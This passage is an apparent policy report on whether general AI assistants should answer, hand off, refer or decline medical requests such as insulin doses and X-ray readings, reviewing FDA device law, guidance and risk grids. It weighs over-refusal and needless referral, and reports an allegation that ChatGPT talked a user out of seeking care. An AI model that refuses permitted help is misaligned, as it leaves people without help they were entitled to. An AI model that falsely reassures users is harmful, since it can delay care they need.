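# When a general AI assistant should hand medical requests to regulated tools or decline them

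## The question and the argument behind it

General AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude get many medical requests. Some are for tasks that regulated medical devices also perform, such as calculating an insulin dose or looking for disease in a scan. An assistant could answer such a request as it would any other, pass it to a tool that a regulator has reviewed, send the person to a clinician, or decline.

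People bring a range of medical requests to a general AI assistant. Someone with diabetes describes a plate of food and asks, "how many units should I take for this meal?" Someone else uploads an image and asks, "what does this chest X-ray show?" A third person has a radiologist's written report and asks, "what does this word in my radiology report mean?"

The person asking the insulin question will inject the dose the assistant gives, and a dose that is much too high can kill. To answer the X-ray question, the assistant would have to do a radiologist's job. A definition from a medical dictionary would answer the question about the report, and a radiologist has already done the reading.

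Requests about health are now routine. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and a fifth to understand lab results. OpenAI counted 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health in January 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, 2026) and more than 300 million by July (the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health*, 2026). None of these figures separates requests for a dose or a scan reading from questions about sleep or diet. But if only one in a thousand of those 300 million people asked for a dose or a scan reading, that would be 300,000 people a week.

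### Five ways to respond

The assistant could answer the insulin question with a number of units. That would be a directive output, meaning an answer that points the user to a particular action. Or the assistant could inform without directing. It could explain that a meal dose depends on the carbohydrate in the food, the current glucose reading and settings that a clinician chose for that person, and let the user calculate the dose.

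A hand-off passes the request to a specialist tool. The assistant may call the tool itself, sending it the figures and relaying the result in the chat, or tell the user which tool to open. A referral directs the user to human help, such as a diabetes nurse or, if the user is already shaking and confused, an ambulance. Declining means withholding the number, whether or not the assistant offers other help.

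Real replies combine these five responses. One that withholds the dose, explains what determines it and gives the phone number of a diabetes clinic has declined, informed and referred. Distinguishing the five is still useful because they go wrong in different ways. A wrong answer does harm by giving the wrong dose, while even a sound referral does harm if the clinic is closed and the person needs the dose for a meal that is ready.

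The same five responses apply to the X-ray. An answer would give a finding, such as fluid around the left lung. Informing would mean explaining how radiologists read a chest X-ray. A hand-off would go to image-analysis software, and a referral would go to the doctor who ordered the scan, who may well already have a radiologist's report.

Explaining the word in the report only gives the user information. If the word is "atelectasis", the assistant replies that part of a lung has not fully expanded, and nobody has to do anything as a result. Declining would be over-refusal, which means turning down a request that the assistant could have answered safely. The difficulty comes with a natural next question, "So do I need antibiotics?", which asks for treatment advice even though the subject has not changed.

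### What a medical device is

In US law, the word "device" covers more than hardware. It includes any instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency in charge of devices, explains this definition in a briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Whether a product is a device therefore depends largely on its intended use, which is the purpose its maker gives it. The maker's claims, the labelling, the design and the circumstances of sale can all be evidence of that purpose.

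Software can meet this definition with no hardware of its own. FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* uses a definition from an international forum of regulators: software that performs a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. An insulin calculator on an ordinary phone can qualify, but the code inside an insulin pump does not because it is part of the pump. A device function is any software function that meets the legal definition of a device based on the use its maker intends.

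The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Its *How to Study and Market Your Device* sets out the controls for each class. The examples and shares below come from an FDA consumer page.

| Class | Risk | Examples | Share of devices | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest | Elastic bandages | 47% | Mostly exempt from review |
| II | Moderate | Powered wheelchairs, some pregnancy tests | 43% | Mostly 510(k) clearance |
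| III | Highest | Implantable pacemakers, breast implants | 10% | Premarket approval |

Makers in every class have some basic duties, such as registering with the FDA, following good manufacturing practice and labelling the product properly. How much a maker must show before it can sell the product depends on the class.

To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer has to show that its new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The FDA looks at intended use, technology and, where needed, performance tests. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* contrasts this comparative standard with premarket approval, which requires an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective. The term "approved" applies only to devices that pass this second kind of review.

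The law automatically puts a new type of device in Class III, whatever its risk, as FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains. Without De Novo classification, a new low-risk device with no predicate would face the same review as a pacemaker. De Novo lets the FDA put the device in Class I or II instead, and later products can then use it as their predicate.

The difference between "cleared" and "approved" has legal consequences. Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), a law firm's review, found four FDA warning letters since 2017 that cited the rule against presenting clearance as approval. Many of the offending claims were simple, such as a website calling a cleared device "FDA approved". "FDA registered" means even less. The FDA warns consumers that a company's entry in its registration database does not mean the agency has reviewed the product. These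 distinctions matter to anyone who wants an assistant to send people to a regulated tool, because a cleared tool has passed a comparison with an older product for a stated use, but its maker did not have to show that it does better than a chatbot.

### The argument in six premises

According to the FDA briefing, software that analyses a patient's own data and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation is a device and a focus of the agency's oversight. The briefing adds that developers of foundation models, the broad models on which general assistants run, do not generally intend them for use as devices. Two people may therefore be told to "take six units", one by a product that the FDA has reviewed and the other by a product that it has not. After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots do not currently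 fall under the agency's purview.

A device-like request is a request to a general assistant for the kind of output a device function gives, whatever the assistant's own legal status. The case for treating such requests differently is as follows. Italicized titles name the sections that test each premise.

1. Some requests to general assistants ask for what the law treats as a device function. (*When software counts as a medical device*)
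2. The risk in those requests justifies special handling. (*How directive an answer is and how much harm an error does*)
3. The assistant or its provider, and not only the user, is responsible for that handling. (*What providers' policies require, and of whom*)
4. The assistant can recognise the requests reliably. (*Recognising a device-like request*)
5. A regulated tool exists that the user can reach and that gives a safer result. (*Insulin dosing*, *Diagnostic imaging* and *Handing off to a specialist tool*)
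6. Where no such tool exists, referring or declining is better than answering. (*Referring or declining*)

If all six hold, a general assistant should identify device-like requests and hand them to a regulated tool, or refer or decline if no such tool exists. *What the evidence supports* discusses that conclusion.

The argument can still hold if one of its premises fails. Even if the law does not cover an assistant's reply to the insulin question, the dose is just as dangerous, and the case could rest on risk alone. If no regulated tool is available to the user, the conclusion narrows to "refer or decline". It would be more serious if the assistant could not recognize the relevant requests, since it cannot route a request that it has not noticed.

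The legal premise and the risk premise are easy to confuse, but the risk premise needs its own support. Nearly half of all devices are in Class I, the same class as elastic bandages, so a request can match a device function without much potential for harm. The risk seems to depend partly on how far the answer tells the user what to do and how bad the outcome would be if the answer were wrong.

Responsibility for an AI assistant's medical advice is already an issue in court. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) describes a complaint filed in San Francisco in July 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT, running on the older model GPT-4o, talked a former pastor, Scott Winters, out of seeking care and called his dizziness and blood pressure swings "not something dangerous". Winters says he put off treatment for about six weeks and then nearly died of a blood clot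 in the lungs. His claims include negligence, strict liability and practising medicine without a licence.

These are allegations, and Winters was asking about symptoms, not about a dose or a scan. But the suit still raises the issue clearly. One view is that an adult who consults a chatbot knows it is not a doctor and bears the risk, much as a reader of a medical textbook does. The other is that a company that invites health questions takes on some duty for the answers. The day after Winters sued, OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the company also said ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong.

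Requests for a dose are hard to recognize because their wording doesn't always show their purpose. A user may ask the insulin question as plain arithmetic, without mentioning insulin, and a medical student may type exactly what a patient would. An assistant can miss a real request for a dose or mistake a student's exercise for one. "Reliably" has to cover both errors, and a change that reduces one will often increase the other.

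The premise about regulated tools combines three claims, which are that a suitable tool exists, that the person asking can use it, and that its results are safer than a general assistant's. A tool can meet one of these and fail the others. The law firm Steptoe describes a diabetes app from a company named UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Patients talk to it by voice or text. A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates insulin adjustments under a plan set by the patient's own doctor. The algorithm is a deterministic core, meaning tested code that always gives the same output for the same inputs. So at least one tool exists for insulin, but people whose doctors haven't set such a plan can't use it, and FDA clearance doesn't show whether its results are safer than a general assistant's.

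UpDoc bills the app as the first cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it has not authorised any generative AI device. The agency's 2024 briefing defines such a device as one in which the generative model is integral to what the device does. UpDoc's claim and the spokesperson's can both be true if the agency counts only devices that meet that definition.

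The last premise, which compares referring or declining with answering, depends on what the user would do next. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, and that more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week come from parts of the United States more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. OpenAI has an obvious interest in publishing these figures, but for the people they cover, "ask your doctor" may mean waiting until Monday. The Winters complaint describes the opposite danger, an answer that allegedly kept a man away from care he needed. The person with the plate of food cannot wait that long for a doctor. If the assistant gives no number, they may guess, skip the dose or ask another chatbot, and the premise holds only if those outcomes are on the whole better than what would have followed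 from an answer.

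## When software counts as a medical device

The first premise is that users sometimes ask general assistants for what the law treats as a device function. The US definition of a device covers products that makers intend for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, as well as those they intend to affect the structure or any function of the body. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance on low-risk health products, quotes the definition and describes an exception that Congress added in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The exception excludes several kinds of software from the definition.

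Software's status under the definition depends on whether somebody offers it for the purpose of producing an output such as a number of insulin units or a sentence about fluid around a lung. The definition does not list outputs, and an output has no legal status of its own. The premise therefore depends first on how regulators establish a purpose.

### Evidence of intended use

The current federal rule, set out in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. "Objective" means that the FDA infers the purpose from evidence and need not take the firm's word for it. That evidence can include the firm's claims, the product's design, the circumstances of sale and what the firm knows. If a firm knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises, that knowledge may help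 to show intent.

The rule's one exception covers devices that already have FDA authorisation or are exempt from 510(k) review. The maker of such a device does not take on a new intended use solely by knowing that health care providers use it in a new way. The provider of a general assistant can't rely on this exception, because its product is not an authorised or exempt device and many of the people asking are patients. But the rule permits but does not require the FDA to infer intent from known use, so a company's knowledge that people ask its chatbot about insulin doesn't automatically make the chatbot a device.

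The words "design or composition" entered the rule in 2021. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2021), a law firm's newsletter, lists many kinds of evidence that can bear on intent, including marketing plans, internal documents, "consumer intent" and a product's "well-known uses and abuses". A disclaimer is therefore one piece of evidence among several.

The same output can come from a regulated product or an unregulated one, depending on the product's intended use. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. The app is not a device if its maker offers it for general lighting, but if the maker promotes it to doctors as a light for examining patients, its intended use resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, the instrument for looking into the eye. The phone's manufacturer does not become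 a device maker merely because someone can run a medical app on its phone.

A company that builds on another company's general model can create a medical device even if the model's developer did not. Under FDA policy, a manufacturer includes anyone who creates a software system that gives users a device function through a website subscription, but not firms that only supply hosting or general-purpose computing. The FDA's 2024 briefing makes a similar distinction for AI, noting that the companies that adapt a foundation model are usually not the ones that developed it. OpenAI and Anthropic develop the models and also sell the assistants that the public uses, so they can't say that the medical use belongs entirely to another company's product.

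### The four criteria for exempt decision support

One part of the 2016 exception, section 520(o)(1)(E), exempts some clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's reading of it. The criteria concern what the maker intends a function to do, and the function must meet all four:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system.
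2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The table applies them to three imaginary products, each built to answer one of the opening requests for a patient.

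| Criterion | Insulin dose for a meal | Reading a chest X-ray | Explaining a word in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image or signal analysis | Met if the user types in single readings | Not met | Met |
| Works on medical information | Met if the user types in single readings | Not met | Met |
| Recommendations go to a professional | Not met | Not met | Not met, but it recommends nothing |
| Professional can review the basis | Not met | Not met | Not met, as no professional is involved |

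The insulin column comes almost directly from an example in the FDA's guidance. The software in that example calculates a diabetic patient's bolus, the insulin dose for a meal, from carbohydrate intake, pre-meal glucose and expected activity. The FDA calls it a device because the user is not a health professional and the decision is time-critical. The agency also says readers can assume an example meets any criterion the agency does not discuss for it, so typed-in carbohydrate and glucose figures are acceptable inputs.

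A dose calculator that analysed a day of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body, would also fail on its inputs, because the FDA treats repeated readings as a pattern, whereas it treats a single glucose result as medical information. A calculator that used a photograph of the meal might fail too, because the agency counts a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if nobody took it for one. The guidance has no example with food, so this is an inference, but estimating carbohydrate from a photo to set a dose looks like a medical purpose.

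#### Why answers to patients fail

Congress limited the exemption to software for a "health care professional," and the FDA applies those words literally. It considers software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device. One reason may be the requirement of independent review, since checking a recommendation against guidelines takes training and time. The FDA is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it says gets worse when people must act quickly. A patient about to inject insulin before a meal has little time and usually no clinical training.

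The exemption would not cover ChatGPT's answer even if a doctor typed in the same question. The criterion concerns the maker's intended user, and it is hard to describe a product offered to everybody as one for professionals.

A product that fails the exemption still counts as a device only if it has a medical purpose, because the exemption only removes things from the definition. Not every answer to a patient is therefore a device function, and people dispute whether a general assistant has a medical purpose.

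#### Why reading an image fails

With an X-ray the user's profession makes no difference. If a medical image is an input that the software analyses, the FDA says that the function remains a device, and it counts measuring or enhancing an image, or identifying normal structures in it, as analysis. A product for radiologists with full documentation of its methods would still fail. (*Diagnostic imaging* takes up the guidance's radiology examples.)

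The FDA treats a radiologist's written report differently from the scan it describes, classing the report as medical information. A tool's legal treatment can therefore depend on whether someone uploads a chest X-ray or the radiologist's report on it.

#### Explaining the word, and the question after it

Software that explains "atelectasis" to a patient isn't a medical device, because its makers don't intend it for diagnosis or treatment. It therefore doesn't need the exemption, which it wouldn't qualify for. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* lists medical dictionaries, translations of medical terms and general patient education, even where the software filters the material to suit a patient's characteristics.

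A user who asks "So do I need antibiotics?" is asking for a treatment recommendation. In a similar example, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a health professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The guidance does not extend this leniency to software that sends the same recommendation directly to the patient, because it covers only functions that otherwise meet the criteria.

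### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its September 2022 guidance on decision support without asking for public comment. It reissued the new text on 29 January with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law-firm blog post by Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), compares the old and new versions criterion by criterion.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 text, software that gave a professional one specific output rather than a list of options was a device. The FDA still says that a specific output or directive fails the criterion on recommendations, but it now says it will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets all the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger find it odd that the FDA did not widen its reading of the criterion instead. They point out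 that a policy of non-enforcement lets the agency withdraw the leniency later.

The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores, deleting a statement that a risk score for a specific disease always counts as a specific output. In its new examples, the agency will leave alone software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It will also leave alone a tool that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into one care pathway, but not one that does this for acute back pain after an injury.

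Time-critical functions used to fail the criterion on recommendations. The 2026 text deals with urgency mainly under independent review. Faruq and Deoras (2026) gave the reason in an FDA webinar for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explaining that a hurried professional cannot check the software's reasoning. Gonzalez and Newberger think the move changes nothing in practice, because such software was a device before and still is. But it does seem to matter for the new leniency, which covers a function only if the criterion on recommendations is the only one it fails. Urgency now makes a function fail independent review as well, which is the reason Faruq and Deoras give for excluding the 24-hour prediction.

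The FDA also relaxed what it expects makers to disclose about their methods and now accepts a wider range of patient information as an input. Lawyers disagree about how significant the changes are. Gonzalez and Newberger see a more expansive reading of the exemption and ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The dispute hardly matters for a member of the public asking a chatbot for a dose, because each of the new allowances applies to software for health professionals.

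#### The wellness guidance

The FDA revised its wellness guidance on the same day, and this guidance does apply to consumer products. It covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness, which includes weight, fitness, sleep and stress. A maker may mention a disease if it is well accepted that a healthy lifestyle helps with it, for example by claiming that enough sleep and a balanced diet "may help living well with type 2 diabetes".

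The main change is that a non-invasive wearable may now estimate blood pressure or even blood glucose and remain a wellness product, provided its maker intends the numbers solely for wellness and has validated any that resemble clinical values. The FDA had earlier sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter arguing that measuring blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosis, and Gonzalez and Newberger say the revision "guts" that letter.

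The policy does not cover the insulin question, because the FDA excludes any product whose maker intends its outputs for treatment decisions and gives medication dosing as its example of such a decision. The FDA also excludes prompts that recommend specific clinical action. A wellness product may suggest that a user see a professional, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger object that telling people to seek medical advice without telling them why will confuse them, a fair concern about any referral.

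The guidance permits an assistant to help someone plan meals or improve their sleep. The same conversation can go beyond wellness within one message if it moves from the carbohydrate in a meal to the insulin dose for it.

### Devices that the FDA leaves alone

People often use "unregulated" for two legally different kinds of health software. The first is not a medical device. The second may well be one, but the FDA has decided not to enforce the device requirements because the risk is low. The agency calls this enforcement discretion.

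| Status | Reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | No medical purpose, or excluded by Congress | Medical dictionary, calorie counter |
| Possibly a device, rules not enforced | Medical purpose but low risk | Symptom checklist that lists possible conditions, drug-interaction information for patients |
| Device, rules enforced | Medical purpose, and a failure could endanger patients | Meal-dose calculator for patients, software that reads X-rays |

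Small differences in purpose can move a product between the first two rows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, low-risk software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a medical device. If its maker adds that a healthy lifestyle may reduce the risk of a chronic disease, the software falls under enforcement discretion instead.

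An exclusion that Congress wrote is harder to remove than enforcement discretion, which the FDA can end by changing its own policy. The FDA notes that the health secretary can bring a decision support function back under the device definition only after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must also give notice, allow a period for comment and issue a final order.

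The middle row matters most for general assistants. The FDA's list of functions it chooses not to enforce against includes software that takes a checklist of common symptoms and returns possible conditions, with advice on when to consult a professional. It also includes questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. Many health conversations with chatbots resemble these uses. If a provider intended its assistant for them, the assistant could meet the definition of a device and still face no enforcement. But the fit is imperfect, because the list describes checklists and questionnaires, while a chatbot can weigh a person's whole medical history in open conversation and reassure them that nothing is wrong. The list does not cover personal insulin doses or the reading of scans.

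### Are general assistants devices?

One view is that software is not a medical device unless someone makes a medical claim for it. Meskó and Topol (2023), in *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models*, wrote that a regulator needs rules for language models only if developers claim a medical use, or if someone develops, adapts or directs a model specifically towards medical purposes. They did not think the widely used models of the time met either condition. The FDA's light example supports this view, as does its list of non-devices, which includes general-purpose products such as note-taking apps. Some see this legal result as a loophole. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a 2025 review, describes language models entering medical use "through this gap in regulation".

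A practical argument also supports this view. If software became a medical device whenever its maker knew that people used it for medical purposes, a search engine would be one, since its owner knows that people look up symptoms and medicines. So would a spreadsheet, if its maker learned that people calculate doses in it. A legal test that covers nearly every information product would not help anyone decide which ones need review.

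*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a medical device. The paper was published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard. OpenAI says the service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Martin and Peile answer that a disclaimer cannot settle the matter, because the FDA may also consider the product's design and what the company knows about its use. They argue that people will predictably use the service to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish, and that if OpenAI knows this and builds no barrier against it, the omission is an intentional part of the design.

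The federal rule supports much of this. It counts a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how people use it as evidence, and its carve-out for authorised devices doesn't apply. OpenAI would find it difficult to deny that knowledge, because it has published figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about health. Unlike a search engine, ChatGPT Health has "health" in its name and draws on the user's own medical records, and both differences matter here. Martin and Peile make the point about records when they contrast tailored answers with older resources such as WebMD.

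Their inference from a missing barrier to an intended use is weaker. The design alone does not show whether a company left out a barrier because it wants people to diagnose themselves or because the barrier would also block harmless questions about test results. They also say that the FDA should be obliged to act, but the rule on intended use does not require it to. How OpenAI's safeguards work in practice would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding the intended use.

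Stephen Gilbert, a professor of digital health regulation in Dresden, and four colleagues made a broader claim in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. They summarise it in the Digital Medicine Society's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), writing that language models become medical devices when they "enter the realm of medical decision making". Gilbert also told Healthcare in Europe that almost every medical use of these models needs regulatory control in the EU and the US, and that their lack of explainability rules out non-device status in the US.

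The point about explainability concerns the fourth criterion, independent review. It is a reason to deny the exemption to a chatbot that already has a medical purpose, but it is not evidence that a general assistant has one. It may also be weaker since January 2026, because the FDA now accepts a suitably detailed summary of the general approach. The broader claim is that use makes software a medical device, whatever its maker intended. This has some appeal as a proposal for what the law should be, since a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether it comes from a medical chatbot or a general assistant. But the current US definition depends on the maker's intent, and use is only evidence of that intent.

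Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues make a similar argument about mental health in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*. They reason from what the software does for its users, cite documented harms, including suicides, and argue that chatbots providing therapy-like functions should meet medical device standards.

Under the US rules as written, a plain assistant whose provider makes no medical claims is probably not a medical device. ChatGPT Health is a closer case, and the FDA could make a serious argument that it is one. So far the agency appears not to want to, since commercial chatbots were still outside its purview in August 2026, according to MedTech Dive.

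Anyone who wanted the FDA to act would also have to say which part of the assistant is the device. The FDA assesses products function by function, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. An app with separate buttons for a food diary and a dose calculator is easy to divide this way, but an assistant is harder to divide because it has a single text box for every request. The FDA acknowledged in its 2024 briefing that when the limits of a generative model's output are uncertain, it can be hard to confirm the bounds of a device's intended use and therefore to classify the device by risk.

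### The UK and the EU

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), says in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a model is unlikely to be a medical device if it is directed only at general purposes and its developers make no medical claim. A model is likely to be a device if someone develops, adapts or directs it for specifically medical purposes, or if its developer claims that it can serve a medical purpose.

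This is close to the view that software is not a device unless its developer claims a medical purpose for it, and the post does not list known use as evidence. But the phrase "directed toward" is broad enough that it might cover a health version of a chatbot, a kind of product the MHRA was not discussing in March 2023. The agency also warned developers that device requirements may be difficult for language models to meet, and that this difficulty does not exempt them.

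Under EU law, whether software counts as a medical device depends on its "intended purpose". The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, defines this as the use the manufacturer intends according to its label, instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and clinical evaluation, all of which come from the manufacturer. Under the US rule, circumstances and known use also count, so on paper an American regulator has more room than a European one to look past a disclaimer.

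The regulation covers a European company that fine-tunes a general model for a medical task and makes claims for it, but the company then has trouble complying. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that such a model keeps general capabilities that conflict with the regulation's requirement that providers define, estimate and control a product's risks. A provider can do this for a dose calculator, but hardly for a model that will also discuss any other subject. *Doctor Chatbot*, a 2023 law article, examined the regulation alongside the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and found that some risks might fall outside both.

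In practice, the situation in Europe resembles the American one. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review, notes that general models come with statements against clinical use, but the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. It also says that existing models probably do not meet the device rules.

### Products and requests

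US law treats a product built to tell patients what dose to take with a meal, or to read a chest X-ray, as a medical device. The first premise is therefore correct about the outputs in two of the three opening requests. Whether the assistant itself is legally a device is unsettled for ChatGPT Health, and the premise is probably false for an assistant whose developer makes no medical claims for it.

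Device law does not address how an assistant should classify individual requests, so even a clear ruling on ChatGPT Health would leave that problem open. The law classifies products by the maker's purpose, which the maker can largely decide before release, whereas an assistant has to classify each request mostly from the user's words. For example, the FDA's list of non-devices includes quiz apps for training health professionals. A quiz app could therefore include a question on calculating a mealtime insulin dose and not be a device, while a calculator that does the same sum for a patient is one. The makers of the quiz app and the calculator know which product they are selling, but ChatGPT may get the identical question from a nursing student and a patient, and its provider's intended use is the same both times.

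## How directive an answer is and how much harm an error does

The patient's insulin question is more worrying than the nursing student's because the patient will inject the dose. Perhaps, then, an assistant should go by risk and ignore the legal category. The second premise is that device-like requests are risky enough to justify special handling. Testing that premise requires a way to rank answers by risk.

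FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, offers one. The agency describes the nonbinding paper as a request for early input and says it is not guidance, even in draft. The paper takes no position on whether existing law would allow its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many people had expected draft guidance and that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance came years later.

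The paper covers only functions that meet the legal definition of a device, so it probably wouldn't apply to a plain assistant even if the FDA turned all of it into rules. But the ranking method doesn't depend on that definition, so anyone deciding how an assistant should treat a request can use it.

### The two axes

The FDA looks at what a function does and at how serious the consequences could be if its output is wrong. The first axis measures activity. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it, from least to most independent:

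1. Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Action that a health professional supervises.
4. Fully autonomous action, such as prescribing a medicine with nobody checking.

The second axis is the harm that could result if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk is highest where software acts alone and a mistake could kill. The FDA's examples show how the axes combine. The placements below draw on *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market.

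| What the software does | Activity | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Information | Low |
| Advises whether chest pain needs the emergency department | Information | High |
| Advises how to adjust basal insulin | Information | High |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Lower than for the stroke drug |
| Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke | Autonomous action | Higher than for the antibiotics |

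Basal insulin is long-acting background insulin, as opposed to the dose taken for a meal. Software that only gives advice about it can still cause harm, because a person who follows bad advice injects the wrong amount. The last two rows differ because a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke is caused by bleeding, while an unneeded course of antibiotics usually does much less harm.

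Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to ISO 14971, the international standard under which device makers assess the probability and the severity of harm. As software becomes more independent, there is less human oversight to catch an error, so harm becomes more likely. The risk in a single answer is then roughly a product of three things:

*chance that the answer is wrong × chance that someone acts on it × harm if they do*

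The activity axis bears on the second factor and the consequences axis on the third, but neither measures the first, which is how often the assistant errs. An assistant that gets one basal dose in ten wrong has the same position on the grid as one that gets one in ten thousand wrong. A high position is therefore a reason to demand good evidence about an assistant's answers, but it doesn't show that the answers are bad.

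The third factor, how much harm an error does, can still outweigh the others. Suppose an assistant made one mistake in every thousand answers, whatever the subject. If 100,000 people asked it about poison ivy and another 100,000 asked about basal insulin doses, about 100 in each group would get a wrong answer. The people with poison ivy might itch for longer, while some of those taking insulin could lose consciousness in their sleep.

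### What makes an answer riskier

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it by an output's substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, most people would read "Someone with your readings would usually take 20 units" as an instruction, even though it isn't phrased as one.

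Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that gives a specific number may not make it less directive. The user can still act on the number, and at bedtime the doctor's office is closed. This matters for general assistants because the phrase is easy to add. A provider that classified every reply with a disclaimer as mere information would be judging its replies by their wording rather than by what users are likely to do.

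Patients often can't tell whether an output is right. A diabetes nurse might notice that a dose is ten times too high when a newly diagnosed patient doesn't. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry greater risk for this reason. The agency may also rank measurement, signal-processing and laboratory-type diagnostic functions as higher risk, even when they give no instructions, because users often can't verify the results. The same reasoning seems to apply to the chest X-ray. A user who reads that there is fluid around the left lung hasn't been told to do anything, but can't check the statement against the image, so ranking the answer by directiveness alone would understate its risk.

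Sending people to a doctor can also do harm. The FDA is concerned with both under-escalation, which delays needed care, and over-escalation, which Hall Render says may cause unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxiety and a loss of trust over time. People who have repeatedly been sent to hospital unnecessarily may stay at home when they do need care. The FDA also lists a recommendation to seek emergency care as an example of action-directing information, so an assistant that answers every medical question with a referral is still directing its users.

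### From a question about insulin to a dose

A conversation can start with information and gradually become directive. The FDA is considering assessing conversational devices across realistic sequences of messages instead of one reply at a time. The table follows an imaginary user who takes 18 units of basal insulin each night. The FDA has not published how it would classify such a conversation, so the last two columns are this report's judgements.

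| Turn | What the user wants to know | What the reply gives | Activity | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What basal insulin does | It acts slowly and steadies glucose between meals and overnight | Non-directive | Limited |
| 2 | Why glucose can be high in the morning | Causes include too little basal insulin, late snacks and missed doses | Non-directive | Limited |
| 3 | Whether 190 mg/dL on four mornings running is high | It is above the usual target, and 18 units may be too little | Starting to direct | Serious |
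| 4 | How doctors usually raise a basal dose | Often by 2 units every few days until readings reach the target | Action-directing in context | Severe |
| 5 | Whether to take 20 units tonight | Yes, but talk to your doctor | Action-directing | Severe |

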